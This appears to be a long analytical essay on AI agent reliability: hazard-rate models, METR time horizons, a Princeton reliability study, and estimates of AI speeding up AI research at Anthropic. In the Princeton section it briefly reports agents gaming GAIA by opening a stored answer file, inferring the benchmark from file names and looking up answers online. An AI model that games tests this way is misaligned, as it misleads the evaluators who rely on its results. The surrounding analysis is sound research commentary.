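People often associate the simplest argument for pessimism with Yann LeCun. A language model produces its output piece by piece, and each piece may go wrong. If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the result, the chance of getting through n steps is

p^n

This shrinks towards zero as n grows, however close p is to 1.

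| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Steps an agent completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will almost never complete a thousand steps without an error. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but makes the tasks it has a 50% chance of finishing ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and argues that progress can appear to be levelling off on short tasks when it is still fast on long ones.

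One study tested execution alone by giving models the plan and all the facts needed for a long but simple task. Larger models completed many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. The success rate per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes once the text contained their earlier ones. Larger models were also affected by their earlier mistakes, but models that reason before answering were not.

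The other reply to the compounding argument is that agents can notice and undo their errors. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but repairs nine in ten of those mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. Coding agents do this when they fix whatever fails a project's tests, but it doesn't help with errors that an agent can't undo or never notices. Agents could therefore complete long tasks despite making mistakes, provided that uncorrected errors are as rare as the formula requires.

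### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's results. In place of steps he used minutes of human working time, and he assumed that the hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of work, given that it has not failed so far. An agent's success rate then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and its 50% time horizon, T, is its half-life. For a task that takes a person time t,

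chance of success = 2^(−t / T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Under the constant-hazard model, the 50% horizon is always about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, were 59 minutes and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. His curve fitted the data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one fewer parameter. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about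 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption by fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve, in which the hazard can change as a task goes on:

chance of success = exp(−(t / λ)^κ)

The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls during the task if κ is below 1, so in the second case an agent that gets through the early part becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. The value for humans was about 0.37. These results convinced Ord, who gave up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

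Ord also observed that κ had changed little as models improved. Almost all of the progress came from increases in λ, which stretches the whole curve. When λ doubles and κ stays the same, the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons all double. On this evidence, reliability rises with capability, but the 80% and 99% horizons remain the same fractions of the 50% horizon.

The curves can't show that agents make fewer mistakes as they work through a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. It will succeed at about 47% of tasks that take 100 minutes and 44% of those that take 200, whereas a single half-life would give 22% for the longer ones. The overall hazard seems to fall steeply, even though it is constant within every task, because the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by 100 minutes.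 Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of this kind, however precisely researchers measure it, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

Zhao then tested whether the length of a task affects success on its early steps. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through 100 chains of simple sums in which each step used the previous result. It attempted each chain eight times with 24 steps and eight times with the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued. Most of this drop seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the length from 48 steps to 96 lowered success on the first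 48 by 31.5 percentage points.

These were small models doing sums without tools, so agents may behave differently. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to treat p as a fixed property of a model. It also bears on whether to divide a long job among several agents. *On economics of A(S)I agents*, a forum post, points out that if the hazard falls during a task, each fresh agent starts again at the high initial failure rate. But in Zhao's experiment a fresh start helped. When the model received the correct result of step 24 and did the second half as a separate task, its error rate returned to that of a short task. This requires someone to supply a correct intermediate result, which is easy for sums but difficult for work such as a half-finished market analysis.

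### From 50% to 99%

The half-life model fits more recent AI models poorly. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, a ratio of about 10 rather than the 3.1 that the half-life model predicts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar ratio on METR's earlier set of tasks, with horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. Its 50% horizon was the longest METR had published at the time, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes.

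The choice of curve matters even more at 99% reliability. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is

T × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5)

or about one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 this is about 10 minutes.

METR's logistic curve gives a much shorter time. The log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), are zero at the 50% horizon and 1.39 at the 80% horizon. Moving from 50% to 80% means halving the task length about 3.4 times, from 12 hours to 70 minutes. At 99% the log-odds are 4.60. If each halving adds the same amount to the log-odds, going from 50% to 99% takes about 11.1 halvings, which shortens the task to 19 seconds.

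The table converts these gaps into delays, using METR's 131-day doubling time and assuming that all the horizons grow at the same rate. The last row does the same for a Weibull curve.

| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Delay between 50% and 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, from the 50% horizon | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 2.2 years |
| Logistic, through both horizons | 70 minutes | 19 seconds | 4.0 years |
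| Weibull, through both horizons | 70 minutes | 7 seconds | 4.5 years |

The constant-hazard curve misses METR's 80% estimate by a wide margin, so the longer delays look more plausible. Counting from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, these curves imply that agents would do 12-hour software tasks with 99% reliability sometime between the spring of 2028 and the summer of 2030. The weakness would then be temporary by a five-year standard. Going from 99% to 99.9%, the next step in Karpathy's "march of nines", would take another 1.2 years with a constant hazard and another two years on the logistic curve, so 99.9% might not arrive until early 2032.

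All of this goes far beyond the data, and the delays are illustrations, not forecasts. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If three of its 228 tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent would score below 99%. Ord reports that a fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as a fitted logistic curve does, and that there isn't enough data to tell which curve is right. Hamilton compared the two curves on 14 models and found that each fitted better for seven. He estimates that telling them apart at failure rates as low as one in ten thousand would take more than 10,000 tasks.

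Even the ratio of 10 is uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed an earlier METR finding that curves with one slope for all models predict results on unseen tasks better than curves with a separate slope for each model. The slope of a logistic curve determines the ratio between the two horizons, so some of the differences between models' ratios are probably noise.

Part of the gap may also come from tasks that an agent fails every time. An agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks, for example, may always fail the same fifth of them. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's calculation that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs are all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four. This horizon is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than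 the ordinary one, a difference of a little over five months if horizons double every 131 days. In METR's software tests, then, tasks that agents nearly always fail seem to be a larger obstacle to high success rates than tasks they complete only some of the time.

### The Princeton study

Time horizons record only whether an agent succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University also measured how agents succeed and fail, in a study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

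Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs the researchers reworded the instructions, introduced faults into about a fifth of tool calls, and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and had another language model search the record of the run for broken rules and harm. They turned the results into their twelve metrics:

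- Consistency covers the actions, their order and the resources used, as well as the outcome. The score for outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeed. It is 1 if the runs all end the same way and would be 0 for an even split.
- Robustness is the success rate under faults, changed formats or reworded instructions, divided by the normal success rate and capped at 1.
- Predictability includes calibration, or how well stated confidence matches the success rate, and discrimination, the chance that a random success had a higher confidence rating than a random failure, which is 50% for an agent that guesses. The third metric, based on the Brier score, combines the two by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome.
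- Safety covers how often agents break rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm the violations do.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. For predictability it uses only the Brier metric.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved clearly, and the newest models broke far fewer rules, though their most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most agents handled tool failures well. Rewording a request caused more trouble, and how much varied widely between models.

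Consistency and discrimination barely improved. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more. On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at separating the tasks they got right from the ones they got wrong. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did somewhat better.

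Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that accompanies the study, shows a closer link between capability and reliability than this summary suggests. The four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable. From the least reliable agent to the most reliable, accuracy rises from 17% to 75% and the overall score from 0.69 to 0.87. But about three quarters of that rise in the overall score comes from predictability, and the Brier metric partly measures accuracy itself. An agent that always claimed to be certain would get a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Three of the four most accurate agents are right 79% or 80% of the time and have Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81, so their confidence ratings added almost nothing. The most accurate agent has a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than chance. Much of the measured improvement in predictability may therefore come from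 agents failing less often, not from their getting better at telling when they fail.

The researchers have made two important corrections since the first version. One fixed a statistical error in their formula for outcome consistency, which gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs were not unanimous. Four successes out of five now score 0.36. Outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75% in a blog post by Rabanser and colleagues about the first version, and ranges from 55% to 87% in the corrected table, which also includes newer models. Consistency was therefore higher than they first reported, but they still find little improvement over time.

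The second correction concerned GAIA. Researchers at Princeton found that agents could open a stored file containing the answers, could tell from file names which benchmark they were taking, and sometimes looked up the answers on websites that hosted copies. The researchers fixed these problems and repaired faults in the scaffold, one of which had made agents fail every task that involved a spreadsheet.

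Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on only two benchmarks, one of which had just 26 tasks, and this is a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. They used a single scaffold for each benchmark and a language model to judge safety. They also turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than they were in the tests. Averaging different metrics into one number also involves judgement. Most models were already close to the maximum score for robustness to failing tools, so that part of the overall score had little room to rise.

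The study's newest models are from the spring of 2026. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Evidence on later models has to come from other tests. GPT-6 Astra had three tries at each of the everyday tasks in *ShellBench*, and its results give an outcome consistency of about 0.77 on the Princeton formula. That is within the range of the older models, even though using three tries instead of five tends to raise the score. Because the tasks are different, this is only weak evidence that consistency has not jumped since the spring.

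Results on the very easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam* are more encouraging. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right. If its errors fell at random, it would get about 70% of the sets of sixteen entirely right, but it got 92.4%. Its mistakes are concentrated in a few questions, which makes them easier to find and fix than errors that could turn up anywhere.

### If agents become accurate enough

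Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that perfect capability would make it redundant to measure reliability separately, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can be certain every time without being overconfident. But they think this has little practical importance, because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones. Until agents are perfect, they argue, it matters whether an agent fails on the same identifiable tasks each time or on different tasks from run to run.

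For consistency, the objection is stronger than they allow. If an agent's average success rate is a, and a is above one half, its expected outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 36% at a success rate of 80%, but 81% at 95% and 96% at 99%. So if success rates on a given kind of task keep rising, inconsistency on that kind of task will have to shrink, even before agents are perfect.

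Rabanser and colleagues also calculated that agents would be fully reliable in three years if the trend in the first version of their paper continued in a straight line. They don't believe this will happen, because they too expect each extra nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) to be as hard to gain as the last. There is little data to support either the straight line or the slower path.

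Discrimination has no such minimum. An agent can be right 99% of the time and still be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. That would hardly matter for work that people can easily check, or where mistakes do little harm. But if an accounts department used the agent to pay 10,000 invoices a month, about 100 payments would be wrong, and the agent's confidence ratings wouldn't help the department find them.

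## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Projections of when agents will become reliable mostly assume that progress will continue at the pace of recent years. Agents will become reliable sooner if AI has already sped up the research that produces better AI. Two measures of this speedup are easy to confuse. Research acceleration is the pace of AI progress divided by the pace it had before AI contributed much to AI research. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work to match what they now achieve with AI's help. Uplift is normally the larger number, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and working faster does not give them more chips.

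### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of research acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was published on 5 November and covers only one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

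METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a checkable answer, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of those who worked on the assessment shared this judgement.

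The team saw much more than outsiders usually do, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's internal systems. Anthropic could refuse requests, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

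### How to put many tests on one scale

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). No single test could cover the whole period, because the tests that separated good models from bad ones in early 2024 were too easy by 2026. An index can cover it by combining many overlapping tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, traces the approach to item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who took different exams.

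In the usual version, each model has a capability C. Each test has a difficulty D and a number a that sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. The expected score of a model on a test is

1 / (1 + exp(−a (C − D)))

A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce the known scores. A model doesn't need a score on every test. If one model has scores on an easy test and a medium one, and another has scores on the medium test and a hard one, their results on the medium test make it possible to compare the easy and hard tests.

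Suppose a test has a difficulty of 140 and a is 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, and models at 150, 160, 170 and 180 should score 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Each step is ten points on the index, but the first raises the test score by 23 percentage points and the last by only three. The index therefore corrects for the way scores flatten near the top of a test. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, but this does not affect a measurement of acceleration, because METR compares the slopes before and after October 2025 by dividing one by the other, which cancels the unit.

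The correction becomes unreliable when models approach full marks. In the example, scores of 98.2% and 99% differ by six points on the index, and a few badly written questions could produce that difference. Bot Mutiny reports that METR lists the growing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks among the weaknesses of its estimate. Kinniment and colleagues, who test public models at METR, also found that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

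The AECI covers work that is easy to verify, so a rise in the index may not mean that AI has improved at less clearly defined work.

### Between 1.1 and 2.9

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on the AECI since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, one year brings as much progress as 23 months did previously, with an interval from 18 to 34 months.

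The interval accounts only for noise in the data under one method of analysis. When METR varied its analytical choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the result depends partly on choices about which reasonable people could disagree.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high because it compares the past year with too slow a starting pace. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its scores the better guide to real ability. The public evidence doesn't show which is right.

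The estimate has also risen with newer models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls an estimate of at least 1.5 in the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and one of about 1.7 in the documentation for a later Haiku model, one of Anthropic's small models. A measurement that changes this much within weeks rests on few data points. On the other hand, METR does not seem to have found the result it hoped for or expected. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

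### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace of progress rose by 90% and AI caused 80% of that rise, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times its old pace, and AI would be making it about 1.6 times faster than that. Applying the same share to the all-developer estimate of 1.4 gives an AI speedup of about 1.3 times. Either speedup would end agents' weaknesses sooner, but neither resembles an intelligence explosion.

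The 80% figure is a judgement, not a measurement. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR said it had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about that role. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the first gains, in late 2025.

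METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. If AI has sped up progress, it has therefore done so mainly by writing code, running experiments and analysing results under human direction. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure that AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, since people still supervised and approved that work.

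Readers cannot fully check METR's reasons for crediting AI because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions. The redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of what might hold research back. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, since a list of which techniques worked best would be valuable to a competitor.

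Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true of the claim that progress has sped up. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. So the redacted evidence is unlikely to contain simple proof that AI is responsible for the speedup. METR also notes that criticizing redactions could lose it access to companies in future, and the fact that it criticized them anyway is some reason to trust the rest of what it says.

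### Reinforcement learning, a year late

The rival explanation that best fits the public data comes from the blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong. It starts from an earlier acceleration, when the best score on the ordinary ECI began to rise about twice as fast as before. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, puts the increase in pace at 90%, and notes that it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

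According to nostalgebraist, that speed-up came almost entirely from OpenAI. Its models pulled ahead of everyone else's, so for a while the industry's trend was nearly the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's trend has no break in 2024 but does have one in late 2025, which is visible even without the AECI or any unreleased models. Much like OpenAI's, it is a sudden doubling of the slope, which then stays roughly constant. Nobody credited coding agents with the first break, because agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused it, so nostalgebraist questions crediting them with the second. Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later and got the same benefit from it.

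If this is right, two companies have each roughly doubled their pace once, at different times, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Anthropic started from a slightly higher pace than OpenAI, so its doubled pace is also slightly higher, which has let it catch up and take the lead. This would also explain why METR gets a lower figure of 1.4 when it includes all developers, since the comparison period then already includes OpenAI's faster pace.

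METR's public findings partly agree with this. METR lists an unusually slow historical pace at Anthropic as one reason the acceleration might be smaller than it estimates, and it accepts that something other than AI helped in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree mainly about what has kept the pace high since then. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR thinks a mixture of causes may have started the acceleration, but that AI is probably the large majority of the reason it has continued. She adds that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this belief. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version.

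The finding about training compute does not refute nostalgebraist's argument, because a company can move computing power from pre-training to reinforcement learning, or get better at reinforcement learning, without its total compute growing any faster. Timing supports METR a little more, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. But nostalgebraist's argument is about when reinforcement learning became large in scale, which could have been later, and researchers can rarely date a break to within a few months. Epoch AI's date of April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

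The boost from reinforcement learning may also fade, because a company can't keep raising the share of its compute that it spends on this training. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), suspects in *dprkay's Shortform* that this share is already too high to double again. If so, a pace that stayed high through 2026 would need another cause, and AI's help is the obvious candidate. But by nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's faster pace lasted well after 2024 without slowing, so a boost of this kind may take years to fade.

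The two explanations can both be partly true. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier rather than from more research effort, but still credits AI with a large increase in research labour. Agents may also have made reinforcement learning itself more productive, for example by helping to build training environments. The public data cannot separate these effects, because both explanations predict a straight line with about twice the old slope for the first year or so.

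### One unusually large model

A simpler explanation is that Anthropic built a bigger model. Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier, larger than the Opus models that had been the company's best. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis from the time of its release, suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more training compute than Anthropic's trend would predict. If so, the jump could be temporary, with progress slowing again as compute returned to the trend.

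Some of Anthropic's own figures fit this. On the AECI, the company placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend line for its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released later, only one point above. If AI had sped up research in general, Opus 4.7 should also have benefited, unless the gains had not reached it yet.

METR has two public reasons for rejecting the idea that a single jump explains all of the acceleration. First, training compute did not start growing faster, as it would have to if scale alone had driven the acceleration. Second, the results from unreleased models don't fit a single jump. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos Preview and the same pace before and after it. But when the newer internal models are included, scores also climb faster after the jump than they did before.

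The step may still account for part of the increase. dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph in several ways. METR's trend since October 2025 rises by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before then. Once dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos Preview, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the model, raised this to 1.69. dprkay tentatively concludes that the pace is now about double the old one, but was closer to one and a half times the old one for much of 2026.

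These are a forum user's fits to a small number of points with wide error bars, and dprkay warns that the pattern may be noise. Still, they show how a figure of about 1.6 can come from the same graph as METR's 1.9. They are also compatible with causes other than AI or size. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it was not AI.

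### What Anthropic had told the public

Three months earlier, in August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because it is part of one threshold for extra precautions in Anthropic's policy. As Cotra summarizes it, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating research.

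METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite. Brinsa describes its central estimate as just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

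In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra reads METR's later assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed it, while the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

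Anthropic and METR therefore disagreed mostly about wording, and their numbers are close. Because METR worked from Anthropic's data, this agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would be, but it does make it unlikely that either side badly misread the data. Anthropic also has a motive to report a high figure, which may impress investors, and a motive to report a low one, which would keep it below its own threshold.

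### Code and staff estimates

Most other evidence concerns labour uplift, and much of it comes from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its shared projects as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Even a true eightfold gain in programming would speed up research as a whole by much less, because of Amdahl's law.

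Tom's Hardware reports more of Anthropic's figures. Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, and in May it succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. In a recurring test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This test is closer to real AI research than counting lines of code, but it covers only one kind of task, which a computer can score. The figures came out days after Anthropic filed to go public, and nobody outside the company had audited them.

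Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. In November 2025, wunan, a LessWrong user, pointed out that heavy users at Anthropic had reported a median uplift of 2x from Claude Opus 4.5, and a mean of over 3x. For Mythos Preview, the company reported an uplift of 4x. METR surveyed technical workers about the value of their work rather than their speed, according to its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.

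| When | Who answered | Reported gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Heavy users at Anthropic, about Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2×, mean over 3× |
| Early 2026 | 349 technical workers surveyed by METR | Median 1.4× to 2× in value |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic staff, about Claude Mythos Preview | 4× |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff, in informal polls on Slack | Up to 12× |

Anthropic's figures rise steeply, but they rely on people's estimates of their own productivity gains, which few people can judge well. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold uplift would mean AI was as valuable to the company as having its technical staff do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast without AI. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely. An engineer who finishes a program in a quarter of the usual time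 may well report a fourfold gain, even though the rest of the job takes as long as before.

METR gave the October polls little weight because staff had answered without much deliberation. In its May 2026 review of an earlier risk report, METR had already criticized an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and had pointed out that Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one. That survey supported the claim that AI was not yet close to automating research, so METR has been sceptical of staff opinions on both sides of the question.

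The highest answer, twelve, is still at least in the right region if METR's main estimate is correct. Cotra calculates that doubling the pace of progress would by now take a labour uplift of roughly ten.

### Trials with software developers

A 2025 trial by METR gives good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without it.

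The developers had therefore misjudged the time they needed by a factor of about one and a half. If Anthropic's heavy users made the same size of error in November 2025, a median uplift of two was really about 1.3. But the trial tested the tools of early 2025, on projects where the developers already knew what to do, so it does not show that AI slowed anyone down a year later.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, but that the method has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk working without it. AI probably helped least with the tasks that remained, so the raw data understate its effect. Many developers had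 also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any single task hard to interpret.

The trials have a major advantage over the rest of this evidence because they compare work with AI to similar work without it. No laboratory has published such a comparison for AI research itself. To make one, a laboratory would have to take agents away from some of its researchers for months while every competitor was using them.

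### Other laboratories

METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented, and no outsider seems to have published anything comparable about OpenAI or Google. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI, but they tested how the company monitors its agents, not how fast its research is going.

OpenAI's figures, such as its count of days of agent work for each day of human work, mostly show how much its researchers use agents. dprkay estimates from a graph OpenAI published that use by researchers at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to the equivalent of $7,500 a day. OpenAI's actual cost is probably much lower, since that figure seems to be based on the prices customers pay. Such spending shows that OpenAI finds agents useful, but not how much faster its models improve as a result.

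Public test results, a rough check on the industry as a whole, show less acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. A steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, as dprkay points out, so if the index rose twice as fast, time horizons should double in half the time. But METR's November estimate of the doubling time, about 110 days, is between its two earlier ones, 131 days measured from 2023 and 89 days measured from 2024. METR changed its tasks between the earlier estimates and the November one, which could hide a modest speed-up, but a doubling of the pace across all developers would be harder to miss.

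This is what nostalgebraist's account predicts, because OpenAI's faster pace was already setting the trend in 2024 and 2025. It does not refute METR's estimate, which was for one company. Outsiders also see each model months after the laboratory starts using it, and OpenAI began its heaviest use of agents only in the summer of 2026, so most of the benefit would not yet appear in its released models. If AI's help doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI's trend should steepen a second time during 2027. Reinforcement learning can't easily explain such a change, since OpenAI has already had the gain from it.

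## Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, that pace could now hold steady, fall back or keep rising. If it stays at double the old pace, the wait for more reliable agents would be half as long. If each improvement also made the next one arrive sooner, even weaknesses that need a new method might disappear within a few years. The outcome depends on how much more research better AI can do and how quickly improvements become harder to find, since researchers tend to find the easiest ones first.

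### A model of the feedback

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much a developer can get out of a fixed stock of chips, and let R be the amount of research effort. In the simplest model,

growth rate of S = k × R^a × S^(−b)

where k is a constant. The number a sets how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The number b sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

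As long as people do the research, R depends mainly on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, R rises in proportion to S, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(a − b), so progress accelerates if the ratio r = a / b is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

If b is 1, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r − 1). Each doubling therefore takes about 13% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 23% more if r is 0.7. The table assumes that the first doubling takes twelve months.

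| Doubling of S | Months at r = 0.7 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| Third | 18.2 | 12 | 9.1 |
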